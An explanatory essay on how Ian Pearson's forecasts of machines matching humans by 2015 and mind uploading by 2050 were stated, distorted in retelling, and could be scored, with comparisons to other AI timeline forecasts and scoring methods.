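# Predictions of brain download by 2050 and of machines surpassing humans by 2015, and how such dates are judged

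## The predictions and who made them

In 2005 and 2006, the British futurologist Ian Pearson, who then worked for the telecoms company BT, made two forecasts that newspapers and websites repeated widely. He predicted that people would be able to download their minds into machines by about 2050, and that computers could match or surpass human intelligence from about 2015. The 2015 forecast can now be scored, but the 2050 forecast has to be assessed before its date arrives. Both judgements depend on what Pearson actually said. He gave several dates for much the same events, and other people often changed his wording when they repeated it.

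Pearson graduated in applied mathematics and theoretical physics from Queen's University Belfast in 1981, according to *Ian Pearson*, a biography from the speaker agency Speakers Den. He spent four years at Shorts Missile Systems, joined BT Laboratories as a performance analyst, and later worked in network design, cybernetics and mobile systems. He was BT's futurologist from 1991 to 2007. He explained how he made his predictions in a 2006 interview with the website ITWales, which Nova reproduced in *Interview of BT Futurologist Ian Pearson*. He followed research projects as they started, combined them with other people's research, and tried to guess what companies would build from the combination and whether anyone would want it. He said his only tools for filtering the results were common sense and some business intuition.

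### Four terms

Mind uploading means transferring or copying a particular person's mind to a computer. In 2005 the press called it "brain download." In *Silicon Immortality*, the neuroscientist David Eagleman (2009) described the usual version of the idea, which is to copy the structure of a brain digitally and then run the copy. He expected this to become possible well before anyone understands how brains work, because copying requires storage and simulation more than theory. He also said that the idea assumes the computational hypothesis of brain function. This hypothesis holds that a mind consists in what the brain computes, so the same computation on other hardware would give the same mind. If it is wrong, a faithful copy of the structure might still lack whatever makes the mind.

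Whole brain emulation is a computer model that reproduces the workings of an entire brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. It is the usual proposed route to uploading, which also requires the model to carry a particular person's memories and character.

Human-level AI is a machine that can do almost any intellectual task a person can. Forecasters define it differently, which explains some of the disagreement between their dates.

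The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly all intellectual work, in a paper he first circulated in December 1997. Bostrom (1997) included scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skills in that work, and left open whether the superintelligence would run on a digital computer, a network of computers or cultured brain tissue. His definition does not require consciousness. Pearson often made consciousness part of his claim, which adds a second condition that is much harder to test than intellectual ability.

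### What Pearson said, 2000 to 2015

In *Technology Timeline*, an article for BT's technical journal, Pearson (2000) predicted that machines would catch up with human intelligence "in overall terms" before 2020, with a few things left that only people could do. He began by acknowledging that nobody knows what life in 2020 will be like and that guessing is fun, but he hedged little after that. He wrote that "synthetic intelligent life forms" would share the planet with people by 2020. Machines would produce most new knowledge, some of it beyond human understanding, and people would move into what he called the care economy, where work centres on human contact.

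In December 2001 he told a technology news site that AI would soon make robots more intelligent than humans. *Humans extinct by 2040, says BT boffin* (Lee, 2001) reported his nearer, more concrete prediction that by 2011 an AI would have passed GCSEs and A levels, the exams that pupils in England sit at about 16 and 18, and gained a degree.

The firmest version of the 2015 date comes from the following year. In *Re: New Scientist Note: Singularity by 2010?*, a post to an internet mailing list, Hal Finney (2002) quoted a passage he had found on the web and attributed to Pearson. It begins, "By 2015, computers will catch up in overall intelligence with humans". By then, the machines would be designing their successors, each generation faster and smarter than the one before. By 2020 machine knowledge would greatly exceed human knowledge, and by 2048 computers would be approaching physical limits.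 Finney was replying to a report in which Pearson spoke of a prototype design for something perhaps 50,000 million times smarter than the human brain, with a target date of 2010. Finney suspected that someone had made a mistake in transcribing a spoken discussion. He did not trust the later dates either, and thought that people turned to futurists more for entertainment than for information.

By February 2005 Pearson's wording had loosened. The Kurzweil Library's *Inside the future* (2005), a digest of a Sydney Morning Herald article, quotes him as saying that computers as smart as human beings were "possible any time after 2015". The passage that Finney copied said "by 2015", which sets a latest date, whereas the new wording sets only an earliest one. If the first human-level machine arrived in 2040, the 2002 statement would be wrong by 25 years and the 2005 statement would be right.

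Pearson's forecast about downloading appeared in the Observer, a British Sunday newspaper, on 22 May 2005. An AFP report of the same day, *Death Could Be Averted By 'Downloaded Brains', British Futurologist Says* (2005), carried his words abroad. "By 2050 we would expect to be able to download your mind", he said, so that death would not be a major career problem. This would be feasible for the rich by 2050, but the poor would probably have to wait until 2075 or 2080, when it would be routine. He also said that it was "possible to make a conscious computer" of superhuman intelligence before 2020, though he acknowledged that not everyone agreed. He said a main reason for building such a machine would be to give computers emotions, so that an aircraft's computer would fear a crash more than its passengers did. He presented the dates as extrapolations from the pace of computing and supported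 them by comparing a games console with the brain.

The interview thus contains two claims of unequal strength. About 2050 Pearson said what he expected. About 2020 he said what was possible.

The 2015 date appeared again in September 2006, when WelshBint (2006), a contributor to the technology forum Slashdot, summarised the ITWales interview in *BT Futurologist On Smart Yogurt and the $7 PC*. WelshBint wrote that Pearson believed the first computers as smart as people would appear "by 2015", a phrase that is the contributor's paraphrase. WelshBint also reported that Pearson placed himself among the 30% to 40% of AI researchers who, by his estimate, accepted "strong AI", by which he meant that nothing about the human brain is beyond a machine.

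He kept to 2020 for some years afterwards. A 2009 letter to Times Higher Education objected to his suggestion that reverse engineering the brain would deliver conscious machines by 2020. By late 2015 he had moved the date. In an interview promoting a Terminator film, published by Trusted Reviews as *Robots could dominate humanity by 2025, says futurist*, he said that a computer both conscious and "smarter than a human being" could exist within ten years. He also argued for holding such machines back until 2040 or 2045, when people would be able to augment their own brains and would have less to fear from the machines.

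Between 2000 and 2015, Pearson gave several dates for machines overtaking people. He first put it up to twenty years away, then thirteen, then about ten, and in 2015 he again put it ten years away.

### The BT Technology Timeline

Three months after Pearson's Observer interview, BT published a document he co-wrote that gave other dates. *2005 BT Technology Timeline* (Neild and Pearson, 2005) lists hundreds of possible developments by field, each with a window of five years or a decade. It places expert systems that surpass average human learning and logic in 2011–2015, machine knowledge exceeding human knowledge in 2016–2020, and robots "physically and mentally superior to humans" in the 2030s. The robotics list places robots with polymer muscles and strong AI in the 2040s, which is odd if robots have surpassed people mentally a decade earlier. The medical list places an "artificial brain"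 and a "brain in jar" in the 2040s. Neither entry has an explanation, and an artificial brain could be much less than an emulation of a human one.

The predicted dates for AI earning academic qualifications had also moved later. In 2001 Pearson expected an AI to have a degree by 2011. The list from four years later gives 2008–2012 for a GCSE, 2011–2015 for an A level, 2013–2017 for a degree and the 2020s for a PhD.

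Uploading does not appear in the main lists at all. It stands in an addendum of "wild cards", an idea that the editors credit to John Petersen of the Arlington Institute. A wild card in this kind of work is an event that would matter a great deal if it happened and that nobody can confidently schedule. Most of the entries are catastrophes, such as asteroid strikes, nuclear war and the collapse of the internet. The heading describes them as things that could happen almost anytime, and the column of years beside them has the title "Earliest". Three of the entries for 2015 concern machine minds:

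- "Computers and robots become superior to humans"
- "Self-aware machine intelligence"
- "Computers/Robots think like humans"

The entry "Immortality chip - people move into cyberspace" is dated 2075, as is the invention of time travel. Faster-than-light travel is dated 2100.

A list of the same kind had already reached the press in July with different windows. A digest of an article in the Mirror, a British tabloid, The Kurzweil Library's *Futures Market* (2005), has computers possibly becoming more intelligent than their creators in 2031–2035, and the contents of a brain transferred to a computer in "2051+". Between February and August of one year, Pearson and his department therefore offered these dates:

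| Event | Pearson in interviews | List in the Mirror, July | BT timeline, August |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines match or pass people | Possible any time after 2015 (February); possible before 2020 (May) | 2031–2035 | 2030s in the main list; 2015 at the earliest as a wild card |
| Mind uploading | 2050 for the rich, 2075 or 2080 for others | 2051 or later | 2075 at the earliest, as a wild card |

Some of these dates can be reconciled. The February quotation, the main list and the wild card are consistent if 2015 was the first year in which Pearson would not rule the event out and the 2030s were when he expected it. An artificial brain in the 2040s could be a step towards uploading for the rich in 2050, and 2075 is close to when he thought the procedure would become routine. This reading does not fit the 2002 passage, in which computers *will* catch up *by* 2015. It also fits poorly with the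 August addendum, in which 2075 is the earliest year for people to move into cyberspace, not the year in which everyone can afford it.

The timeline's editors, Ian Neild and Pearson, wrote of its entries that "we are just saying they are possible", and that neither they nor BT took part in all of the research behind them. Their sources were the previous edition, the web, magazines, newsletters and conversations with experts. They gave no probabilities and did not explain how they arrived at any single year. They meant the timeline to prompt discussion. Companies had often used it to open workshops, and the editors invited readers to ask whether each entry was likely and to argue about whether its date was too soon or too late. Because Pearson shared the editing and drew on other people's forecasts, an entry is weaker evidence of what he believed than a statement he made in an interview.

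### How "possible" became "will"

Most readers met these forecasts second-hand, in retellings that soon dropped some of the qualifications. Two days after the Observer interview, Engadget's *Pearson sees downloaded brains in our future* (2005) kept the hedge on downloading, which "could become a reality as soon as 2050". But it said Pearson "thinks we'll see" conscious superhuman computers by 2020, although he had only called them possible before then. Another retelling, as summarized in The Kurzweil Library's *Digital Immortality* (2005), said the wealthy "will be able to" download their consciousness by 2050 but described the conscious computer only as possible.

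Headlines had the same effect. A Bangladeshi newspaper ran a shortened version of the AFP report under the headline "Death could be a thing of past by 2050", although Pearson had promised the procedure by that year only to people rich enough to pay for it. In 2001 he had said the human race could be extinct within 30 to 40 years, but the headline on Lee's report was "Humans extinct by 2040".

In 2000, Pearson described people gradually entering a care economy in a scenario for 2020. The trade magazine Travolution, in its *Profile* of him, changed this to everyone living in a care economy "by 2015", with machines more intelligent than people doing the manual and mental work.

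The largest change came in *Forward 150*, Elon University's web timeline of predictions from 2006 and earlier, which introduces its contents as changes that experts thought highly likely. For the years after 2046, its compilers took seven items from the wild-card addendum to the BT timeline, including the immortality chip and faster-than-light travel, but left out the wild-card label and the word "Earliest". In their own entry on brain downloading, they wrote that humans "will be able to" do it by 2050 and added that people will download information *into* their brains, which Pearson had not said in the interview. On the companion page for 2016 to 2025, Elon University attributes to him the projection that robots "will be fully conscious", with superhuman intelligence, by 2020.

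Some of the overstatement came from Pearson himself rather than from retelling. He wrote "will" in 2000, and the passage that Finney found in 2002 is also unhedged. Pearson made both a bold and a cautious version of the 2015 forecast.

### Other futurists' dates

Pearson was one of several people who published dates for these events around the turn of the century. The mathematician and science fiction writer Vernor Vinge made his prediction at a NASA-sponsored symposium in March 1993. According to History of Information's *Vernor Vinge Predicts "The Singularity"*, he said that the technological means to create superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years, and that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) made a case for superhuman AI within the first third of the twenty-first century by comparing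 estimates of the brain's processing power with the growth of computer hardware. He added postscripts to the paper up to 2008. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, predicted in his book *Robot* (1999) that machines would reach human levels of intelligence by 2040 and far surpass them by 2050.

The inventor Ray Kurzweil published *The Singularity Is Near* in 2005, the year of Pearson's Observer interview. The singularity is his name for a point at which technological change becomes so fast that it transforms human life. According to Equinox's *Who wants to live* (2019), he forecasts that in about 2045 AI will surpass human intelligence and people will be able to upload their minds.

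| Forecaster | Year of statement | Event | Date given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vinge | 1993 | Means to create superhuman intelligence | Within thirty years; surprised if before 2005 or after 2030 |
| Bostrom | 1998 | Superhuman AI | By about 2033 |
| Moravec | 1999 | Human-level machines | By 2040 |
| Pearson | 2002 or earlier | Computers catch up with humans overall | By 2015 |
| Pearson | 2005 | Computers as smart as people | Possible any time after 2015 |
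| Pearson | 2005 | Mind uploading, for the rich | By 2050 |
| Kurzweil | 2005 | AI surpasses humans; uploading possible | About 2045 |

Pearson's firm date for machine intelligence is the earliest in the table, eight years before the end of Vinge's thirty years and 25 before Moravec's date. Differences in what was predicted make the gap wider in one respect and narrower in another. Vinge and Bostrom were dating superhuman intelligence, a higher bar than catching up with humans, but Vinge predicted only the means to create it. Only Vinge in this group said how early or how late a date would surprise him, so a reader can tell when he would have to admit a mistake. His thirty years ended in March 2023, but his outer limit of 2030 has not yet passed.

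Bostrom, like Pearson, published more than one date. A few years after the first paper, he argued in *When Machines Outsmart Humans* that human-level machine intelligence "might well appear within the next half century". This later prediction is about less capable machines, allows more time, and is more tentative.

Pearson's date for uploading was close to Kurzweil's, five years later, but came with a condition about wealth. The two men differed more over the order of events. In the summary of Kurzweil's view, AI passes people and uploading becomes possible at about the same time. In his interviews, Pearson put some thirty years or more between the first smart machines and the first downloaded minds, so one of his forecasts could fail and the other succeed.

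## What makes a dated prediction checkable

To be checkable, a forecast needs an event, a date, a probability, and resolution criteria, which are rules fixed in advance for deciding whether the event happened. Pearson gave events and dates but no probabilities or resolution criteria for either prediction, and only hinted at his confidence with words such as "will", "expect" and "possible". A scorer has to supply the missing parts afterwards, and those choices can change whether a prediction is judged correct.

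### A machine as smart as people

The unhedged passage from 2002 is the easiest to rewrite as a checkable question, because it sets a latest date. The question might be: "By 31 December 2015, will a computer exist that matches humans in overall intelligence?" The date is clear, but the event is vague. "Humans" could mean an average adult or the best person in each field. "Overall" could mean every task, most tasks, or an average in which superhuman arithmetic offsets an inability to understand jokes. In 2000 Pearson had allowed for a few things that only people could do, so he probably did not mean every task, but he never said how many exceptions he would accept. The looser 2005 wording has no closing date, so it cannot become a question of this kind.

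Metaculus, a website that collects probabilities from volunteers and scores them, has a question called *Brain Emulation Produces First Human AI*, about whether an emulated human will arrive before any other human-level AI. The question defines the other AI as a digital entity that equals or surpasses people in "most or all core human cognitive capabilities". If a machine has most of these capabilities but lacks the rest, one referee could close the question while another kept it open.

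Two forecasts about 2025 show how much the definition matters. Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than any single human by then. *2025 in AI predictions*, a review, marks his forecast "mostly false" and adds that the uneven abilities of AI systems make it hard to evaluate. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) lists the same forecast simply as a miss. The programmer Victor Taelin offered a bet that his company would have artificial general intelligence by the end of 2025. He defined this as an algorithm that could prove theorems in a proof assistant (software that checks proofs) as competently as he could. The review marks that forecast false without qualification. Taelin's narrow test made his forecast easier to judge, but few people would accept a theorem prover as a general intelligence.

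Pearson's 2001 forecast about exams is also fairly easy to check, because exam boards already have papers, mark schemes and pass marks. A scorer would need to add only a few rules, such as whether the machine must read the paper itself and whether it may have seen the questions before. Passing would not prove that the machine matched people overall, either.

A critic can also make a vague forecast more precise after it is published. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* does this for a prediction by the AI company Anthropic that powerful AI would arrive by early 2027. The article gives Anthropic some credit for making a prediction at all, but says it would have been better with more precision and with intermediate predictions. It gives its own more precise version around a 6% chance of coming true. That estimate applies only to the article's version,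 and Anthropic could answer that it meant something else, as Pearson could have if someone else had written a test for his forecast.

### A downloaded mind

The 2050 prediction is harder to rewrite in a checkable form. Pearson said that the procedure would be feasible for the rich, which could mean a single success in a laboratory or a service on sale. A larger problem is that it is unclear what would count as a success.

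In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a report that grew out of an Oxford workshop, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) separated several things that "downloading" can mean. They call a model a simulation if it reproduces only some of a system's properties, and an emulation if it reproduces all the relevant ones, including the internal chain of cause and effect. A mind emulation is a brain emulation detailed enough to produce the effects of a mind, and a person emulation copies one particular mind. They also rank criteria for success. In a paraphrase by the philosophy blog Pirates and Revolutionaries (2009), the highest levels are, in ascending order, that the copy fills a normal social role such as a job, that it has subjective experiences, and that it is a continuation of the original person.

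An outsider could test whether a copy fills the person's social role, for example by having it do the person's work for a year while colleagues judge the results. The test could not demand identical behaviour, because brains are noisy and probably chaotic. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow into large ones. They therefore ask only that an emulation stay within the range of what the original might have done under the same noise.

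Outsiders can also test whether a downloaded brain has the person's memories. A program trained on someone's diaries and messages could imitate that person well without any brain scan, so a fair test would use facts that the person had never recorded, except perhaps with a referee beforehand.

Observation alone cannot settle whether a person has survived a brain download. Suppose that a scan leaves the original person unharmed, and that both the original and the version in the computer remember the same childhood and pass the same memory test. If the original then dies, the person may have survived in the computer or may only have left behind an excellent likeness. The observable facts are the same either way, so the answer depends on a theory of personal identity, and philosophers disagree about which theory is right. Carboncopies, an organisation that works on brain emulation, calls this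 the "copy problem" and acknowledges that success criteria depend heavily on assumptions in the philosophy of mind.

Specialists often avoid the questions of consciousness and personal identity. When Muehlhauser (2014), in *Randal A. Koene on Whole Brain Emulation*, asked the neuroscientist Randal Koene for his estimates, he specified the social-role criterion to set those questions aside. Pearson's joke that death would not be "a major career problem" fits that criterion rather well, since a copy that kept the job would satisfy it. But the newspapers reported a prediction about escaping death, which would require the copy to be the same person.

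A referee could, for example, settle the question "By 31 December 2050, will a computer model built from a scan of one named person's brain do that person's job for a year, and recall most of a set of facts known only to that person and the referee?" A "yes" would show that Pearson was right about behaviour and memory, but would leave open whether the person had survived.

### Scoring a probability

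With the event settled, the forecaster still has to say how likely it is. The usual measure of success is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed for weather forecasts in 1950. The scorer writes the outcome as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, takes the gap between that and the stated probability, and squares it:

Brier score = (probability − outcome)²

Someone who gives 90% to an event that doesn't happen scores 0.9² = 0.81, while someone who gives it 20% scores 0.2² = 0.04. Lower scores are better, and a person who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25 on each forecast. The scorer then averages the scores over many forecasts.

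Squaring the gap between forecast and outcome means that a forecaster minimizes her expected penalty by reporting what she believes. Suppose she believes that an event has a 70% chance. If she reports 70%, her expected penalty is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she exaggerates to 90% to sound confident, it rises to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25. Whatever she believes, the expected extra penalty is the square of the exaggeration, here 0.2² = 0.04.

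Calibration is a property of a set of forecasts. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 70% chance, about 70% of them happen. Calibration doesn't guarantee that forecasts are useful. Where it rains on 30% of days, a forecast of "30% chance of rain" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone decide whether to take an umbrella. Measuring calibration also takes many forecasts. With only a dozen forecasts at 70%, a well-calibrated forecaster could get anywhere from six to eleven right by luck, and a record of forecasts about the 2050s builds up very slowly. Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) accepts answers until the end of 2100 and is scheduled to resolve in 2300.

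These scoring methods need more than a date. Assuming no computer matched people overall in 2015, Pearson's Brier score is 0.90 if his "will" meant 95% and 0.36 if it meant 60%. Nobody can tell which he meant, so a scorer can only record a miss, whether such a machine arrived in 2016 or in 2100.

By August 2026, AI Forecast Ledger had settled five of its twelve public forecasts about AI, marking one as a hit and four as misses, a hit rate of 20%. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, looked instead at how late things came, and found that a reader would have done pretty well by assuming that whatever AI company leaders promised in six months would take six to eighteen. A forecaster whose errors are that regular is useful despite a poor hit rate, but hit-or-miss marking doesn't record how late each prediction came true.

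For an event that could happen in any of many years, the best forecast is a probability for each period. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, each gave one for an "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
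|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Kokotajlo gave a one-in-ten chance that April 2030 would pass without an automated coder, while Lifland gave it about even odds. All three forecasters made their predictions conditional on AI development going as fast as is technically feasible, so the predictions could not be scored if a government slowed it down. The definition of an automated coder is also awkward because it depends on a choice that no company is likely to face.

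The ranked probability score extends the Brier score to forecasts of when an event will happen. At each of several dates, the scorer takes the probability the forecaster gave that the event would have happened by then, subtracts 1 if it had happened or 0 if it hadn't, and squares the result. The score is the average of these squares. Suppose the first upload takes place in 2052 and the scorer checks at 2030, 2040, 2050 and 2060. A forecaster who was certain it would happen in the 2040s is wrong only at 2050 and scores 0.25. One who was certain of the late 2020s is wrong at three dates and scores 0.75. If the scorer checked only whether the upload had happened by 2050, both forecasters would be equally wrong.

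### What can be learned before 2050

A forecaster who spreads the probability over the years can also work out what to believe while waiting. Two people in 2005 might both give uploading a 50% chance by 2050.

The first forecaster thinks that the breakthrough has the same chance of coming each year until it does. That chance must be about 1.5% for the breakthrough to have a 50% chance of coming within 45 years, because the chance of no breakthrough in that time is 0.985 multiplied by itself 45 times, or about one half. The second imagines a long project with a roughly known length. Her probabilities form a bell curve centred on 2050 with a standard deviation of ten years, so about two-thirds of the probability lies between 2040 and 2060.

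| Chance of uploading by | Constant yearly chance | Bell curve |
|---|---|---|
| 2015 | 14% | 0.02% |
| 2026 | 28% | 0.8% |
| 2040 | 42% | 16% |
| 2050 | 50% | 50% |
| 2060 | 57% | 84% |

In 2026 nobody has uploaded a mind. The first forecaster had given a 28% chance of success by now, so the lack of success changes her forecast. She assumes that success is equally likely in any year if it hasn't happened yet, so her median is again 45 years away, in 2071, and her chance of success by 2050 has dropped to 31%. The second forecaster had expected no success before 2026, so her median moves by only about a month, and she still gives almost exactly a 50% chance of success by 2050.

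Twenty-one years without uploads are only weak evidence about which view is more accurate. The absence of uploads was 99% likely on the bell-curve view and 72% likely on the other, so someone who gave the two views equal weight in 2005 should now favour the bell curve by about 58% to 42%.

Pearson sounds more like the second forecaster. AFP quoted him as saying, "If you draw the timelines, realistically by 2050". If so, the absence of uploads in 2026 doesn't count against his prediction, and even in 2040 it would count only slightly.

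### Milestones

Judging a prediction before its date requires intermediate events with their own dates. The value of these events depends on how much more or less likely they are if the prediction is true than if it is false. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a working emulation of a mouse brain by 2035 has an 80% chance if human uploading will arrive by 2050 and a 20% chance if it will not. A forecaster who starts with a 50% estimate for uploading by 2050 should raise it to 80% if the mouse emulation appears on time and lower it to 20% if it does not. If the two chances were 60% and 50% instead, a missed milestone would lower her estimate only to 44%.

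Pearson published milestones for machine intelligence in the exam dates of the 2005 BT timeline. For uploading, the timeline has little before an unexplained "artificial brain" in the 2040s, which would come too late to give much warning. Other people have proposed earlier milestones. *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century* (2014) names four technologies an emulation needs: scanning the brain, translating the scan into a model, running the model, and simulating a body and surroundings for it. The paper treats tiny probes for gathering neural data as one of the two most uncertain factors.

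An emulation needs all four, so good progress on one is weak evidence about the whole. If each had an independent 80% chance of being ready by 2050, the chance of having all four would be only 41%. In practice they are not independent, because a wealthy and determined research programme would advance them together. But a forecaster who tracks only the growth of computing power, the third item, is assuming that the other three will also be ready.

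Sandberg and Bostrom took up a stricter demand, the computer scientist Nick Szabo's "falsifiable design". Szabo held that the designers of a technology that does not yet exist should list their untested assumptions and propose experiments to reduce the uncertainty, and that a proposal without such a list deserves no weight in any important decision. Sandberg and Bostrom also thought that emulation had an advantage over artificial intelligence here because it has a well-defined goal, whereas AI in 2008 had no clear measure of the distance to success. AI researchers have since built many measures, but whether they track that distance is still in dispute, as the grading of one recent scenario shows.

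### A scenario graded along the way

In *AI 2027*, published in April 2025, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues described month by month how AI might develop up to superintelligence. They included many numbers so that events could show the scenario to be wrong. In a later note, they explained that 2027 had been their single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its own forecast in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026). Its method is to write a detailed trajectory, wait, measure how fast reality is moving along it, and shift the remaining forecast to match. The graders converted each numerical prediction into a pace, where 1 means on schedule. If twelve months of the scenario take eighteen months in reality, the pace is about 0.67. They averaged within categories, then across categories, and put progress in 2025 at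 roughly 65% of the predicted pace. At that rate, the scenario's final stage, from fully automated coding to superintelligence, would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029. Allowing for slower growth in computing power and staff moved it to between mid-2028 and mid-2030.

Individual results varied widely around the average. In the scenario, the best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, rises from 72% to 85% by mid-2025. The actual best score was 74.5%. OpenAI's annualised revenue was about $20 billion, above the predicted $18 billion. Its valuation reached $500 billion in October, four months later than predicted.

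The method was useful because it produced a verdict within a year and a number for correcting the rest of the forecast. One weakness is that the result depends on how the predictions are averaged. Seven of the fifteen numerical predictions concerned computing power, so the graders gave each category equal weight. Had they averaged over individual predictions, the result would have been 75% (the mean) or 84% (the median). They gave reasons for their choice, but they were grading their own forecast. An average can also hide opposite results. In a discussion at Second Thoughts, one of the graders explained that a figure of 80% for finance combined revenue that was ahead of the scenario with a valuation that was behind it.

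Some of the measures used to judge the scenario also changed. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that an AI completes at a given success rate. Progress at the 80% success rate was 0.66 times as fast as on the graph published with the scenario, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a trajectory from the authors' model, progress was 1.04 times as fast. The scenario also estimated "uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up AI research. The authors later decided that their starting value had been too high, and this revision partly explains why measured progress fell behind the scenario. In reply to a reader, AI Futures Project wrote that it wished it had better estimates of uplift.

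The verbal predictions were even less precise. The graders judged most of them to be on pace, including one that companies would update their models "frequently". A reader objected that "frequently" was undefined and that he had taken it to mean daily or weekly retraining.

By August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead put the pace higher, at 70–90%, depending on which metrics they used and how they averaged them. Faster progress may explain part of the rise, but they had also changed the set of predictions. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* drops the mid-2025 benchmark predictions, which included a conspicuous miss on SWE-bench, and the late-2025 predictions about computing power. They also conceded errors in the scenario's account of mid-2026. As far as they could tell, China had not merged its AI projects, and the leading American companies had not reached the level of security described.

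Three months later, the same group reached a very different conclusion in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026). The update drew on an investigation in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as in the past (plausibly 1.3 to 3 times), and that perhaps 80% of the speed-up came from AI itself. The group calculated that, on METR's estimates, this AI-driven acceleration is five months ahead of the scenario. Their most aggressive model had put the probability of an acceleration that large by November 2026 at less than 4%, so its Brier score would be at least 0.92 if METR is right.

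The February and August gradings averaged many kinds of progress, while the November figure covers only the effect of AI on AI research, so it does not simply replace them. That effect had been among the hardest quantities to measure from outside, and the November figure depends on evidence that outsiders cannot fully inspect. The blogger Zvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepted the conclusion but noted that Anthropic had redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks.

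Other data suggest the opposite. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared the scenario with figures from OpenAI and Google on how their staff use AI. He found that the length of real research tasks that OpenAI's systems completed 80% of the time grew far more slowly between June and October than the scenario implied. He thinks that benchmarks favour tidy tasks with clear right answers, while real work is messier. People who accept all the measurements can still disagree about which milestone is closest to the final event. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* notes that someone who thinks benchmarks are a poor proxy may expect human-level AI to arrive late without expecting slow benchmark progress.

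The November authors now think that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, while Zvi, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, puts the chance somewhat below 50%. The November authors define the event roughly as the point at which a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the best human researchers without any AI. Checking the prediction at the end of 2027 will therefore require someone to judge what a company would have preferred.

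## Dates drawn from the growth of computing power

Pearson presented his dates as extrapolations from the rate at which computers were improving. The argument behind such a date has three steps. A forecaster estimates how many operations a second the human brain performs, measures how quickly computers are getting faster, and reads off the year in which they catch up. If the brain is B times as fast as a present-day computer and computers double in speed every d years, then

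years to wait = d × log₂ B

where log₂ B is the number of doublings that make up a factor of B. A computer with a thousandth of the brain's speed needs about ten doublings, so it would catch up in 15 years if each doubling took 18 months.

The date also depends on how much the forecaster assumes someone will pay for the computer. Grace (2015), who leads the forecasting research project AI Impacts, lists willingness to pay among the inputs, along with the price of hardware, how fast that price falls, and the brain's requirements. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, Moravec (1998) expected supercomputers to be more than powerful enough within a decade. But he thought nobody would use a machine worth tens of millions of dollars to do what any person can do, so he based his forecast on a machine costing about $1,000, which he expected to be powerful enough in the 2020s. He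 had once been more hopeful about budgets. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalled thinking in 1974 that an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme could assemble enough computing power in about ten years.

### The PlayStation calculation

Sony unveiled the PlayStation 3 on 16 May 2005, six days before Pearson's interview appeared in the Observer. Pearson said the console had 1% of the brain's processing power, and BetaNews' *Excuse Me, I Have To Download* quotes him as adding that "PlayStation 5 will probably be as powerful as the human brain".

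The interview reports give no calculation, but the remark contains enough to reconstruct one. Going from 1% to 100% takes 6.6 doublings, which would take ten years at 18 months each, ending in 2015, or 13 years at two years each, ending in 2018. The remark about the PlayStation 5 fits the later date better. Sony was releasing a new console about every six years and planned to launch the PlayStation 3 in spring 2006, so the PlayStation 5 would have arrived around 2018.

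The faster version of this reconstruction gives Pearson's date of 2015 exactly, but he can't have arrived at it that way. The passage Finney copied in 2002 already said "by 2015", three years before Sony announced the console. Pearson probably already had the date in mind and used the console to illustrate it.

The calculation also does not explain the 2050 date for downloading. Doubling every 18 months for 45 years makes a computer about a billion times faster, but the PlayStation 3 needed only a hundredfold gain to match Pearson's estimate of the human brain's power. Either he thought that running a copied mind takes far more computing power than the brain has, or he allowed about 35 years for problems that faster computers would not solve.

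### What the hardware did

Sony Computer Entertainment (2005) advertised the PlayStation 3 at 2 teraflops, or two trillion floating-point operations (arithmetic steps such as multiplications) a second. If that was 1% of a brain's computing power, a whole brain would perform 200 teraflops. PlayStation Blog's *Unveiling New Details of PlayStation 5* (2020) lists the later console at 10.3 teraflops, about 5% of the whole-brain figure.

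Sony's 2005 figure was probably generous. Gematsu's *PS5 technical specifications announced* (2020) lists the PlayStation 4 at 1.84 teraflops, which would make it slower than the console it replaced. Sony attributed 1.8 of the PlayStation 3's 2 teraflops to the graphics chip, and by a stricter count that chip managed only about 0.23. A slower PlayStation 3 implies a smaller brain, which brings the PlayStation 5 closer to it:

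| What counts towards the PlayStation 3's speed | PlayStation 3 (teraflops) | Implied brain (teraflops) | PlayStation 5's share of that brain | Doubling time, 2005 to 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sony's advertised total | 2 | 200 | 5% | 6.3 years |
| Main processor, plus graphics chip by the stricter count | 0.45 | 45 | 23% | 3.3 years |
| Main processor only | 0.22 | 22 | 47% | 2.7 years |

Two years after the later of the two reconstructed dates, the PlayStation 5 had less than half the computing power of a human brain, even by the most favourable count.

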